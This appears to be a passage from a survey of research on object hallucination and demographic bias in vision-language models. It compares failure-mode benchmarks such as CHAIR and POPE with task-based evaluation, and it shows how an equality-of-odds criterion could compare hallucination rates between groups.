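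Of the eight papers that measure hallucination, only *Hearsay* compares it between groups of people, and it does so in an experiment where the model receives no image. MultiTrust-X covers all three failures, but uses different tasks and images for each. These gaps are consistent with the findings in earlier sections. The papers are not a random sample, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each design is.

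*Once Correct, Still Wrong* reports that models accepted more false statements in Modern Standard Arabic than in English, and the most in Arabic dialects, even when they remained accurate on the true statements. An average over languages, or a score based only on the true statements, would have hidden this difference in hallucination.

### What each way of organising research is good for

Organising research by failure mode makes results easier to compare. CHAIR has used the same 80 kinds of object since 2018, so researchers can use it to compare an old captioning model with a new diffusion model. Specialists can also separate errors that a general test would combine. *HALP* predicted errors better from activations recorded after the model had processed the question than from image features alone, and the improvement was largest for attribute errors, such as wrong colours. This is a reason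 to study attribute errors separately from absent objects, and researchers running a broad audit might not have checked for the difference.

A weakness of organising research this way is that a score for one failure mode may not apply beyond the task that produced it. In Atabuzzaman and Thomas's tests, the diffusion model Dimple and the left-to-right model LLaVA-NeXT scored within two points of each other on all three sets of POPE questions. But when the models wrote captions, 19.6% of the objects Dimple mentioned were absent from the image, against 14.5% for LLaVA-NeXT. Fairness scores vary even more. When Sasse and colleagues had models guess people's ages from portraits, LLaVA was about 20 points fairer than CLIP across racial groups but less fair across genders.

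Organising research by task lets researchers see several faults in the same output. By scoring the same captions in two ways, Hirota and colleagues found that Equalizer corrected gender words but made the wording around them more stereotyped. The drawback is that many measures fit only one task. A skewed set of search results has no direct equivalent in a caption, and a captioning study can't show how a model answers questions about a person's job.

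Researchers could combine the two by applying the specialists' measures to one set of outputs. Part of the necessary mathematics already exists in the fairness literature. Lee and colleagues describe a criterion called equality of odds, which requires a model to have the same rates of correct and false positives for every group. Applied to an object in a caption, it becomes

$$P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{present}, \text{man}) = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{present}, \text{woman})$$

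$$P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{absent}, \text{man}) = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{absent}, \text{woman})$$

The first line compares recall, as recall disparity does. The second compares hallucination rates, which Weng and colleagues did for the detector GLIP. Suppose a model mentions 70% of real ties for both men and women, but also mentions a tie in 6% of pictures of men without ties and 1% of pictures of women without ties. Its recall is equal for the two groups, but its hallucination rate is higher for men. CHAIR would count the invented ties without separating them by gender, and the gender error rate would not count them at all.
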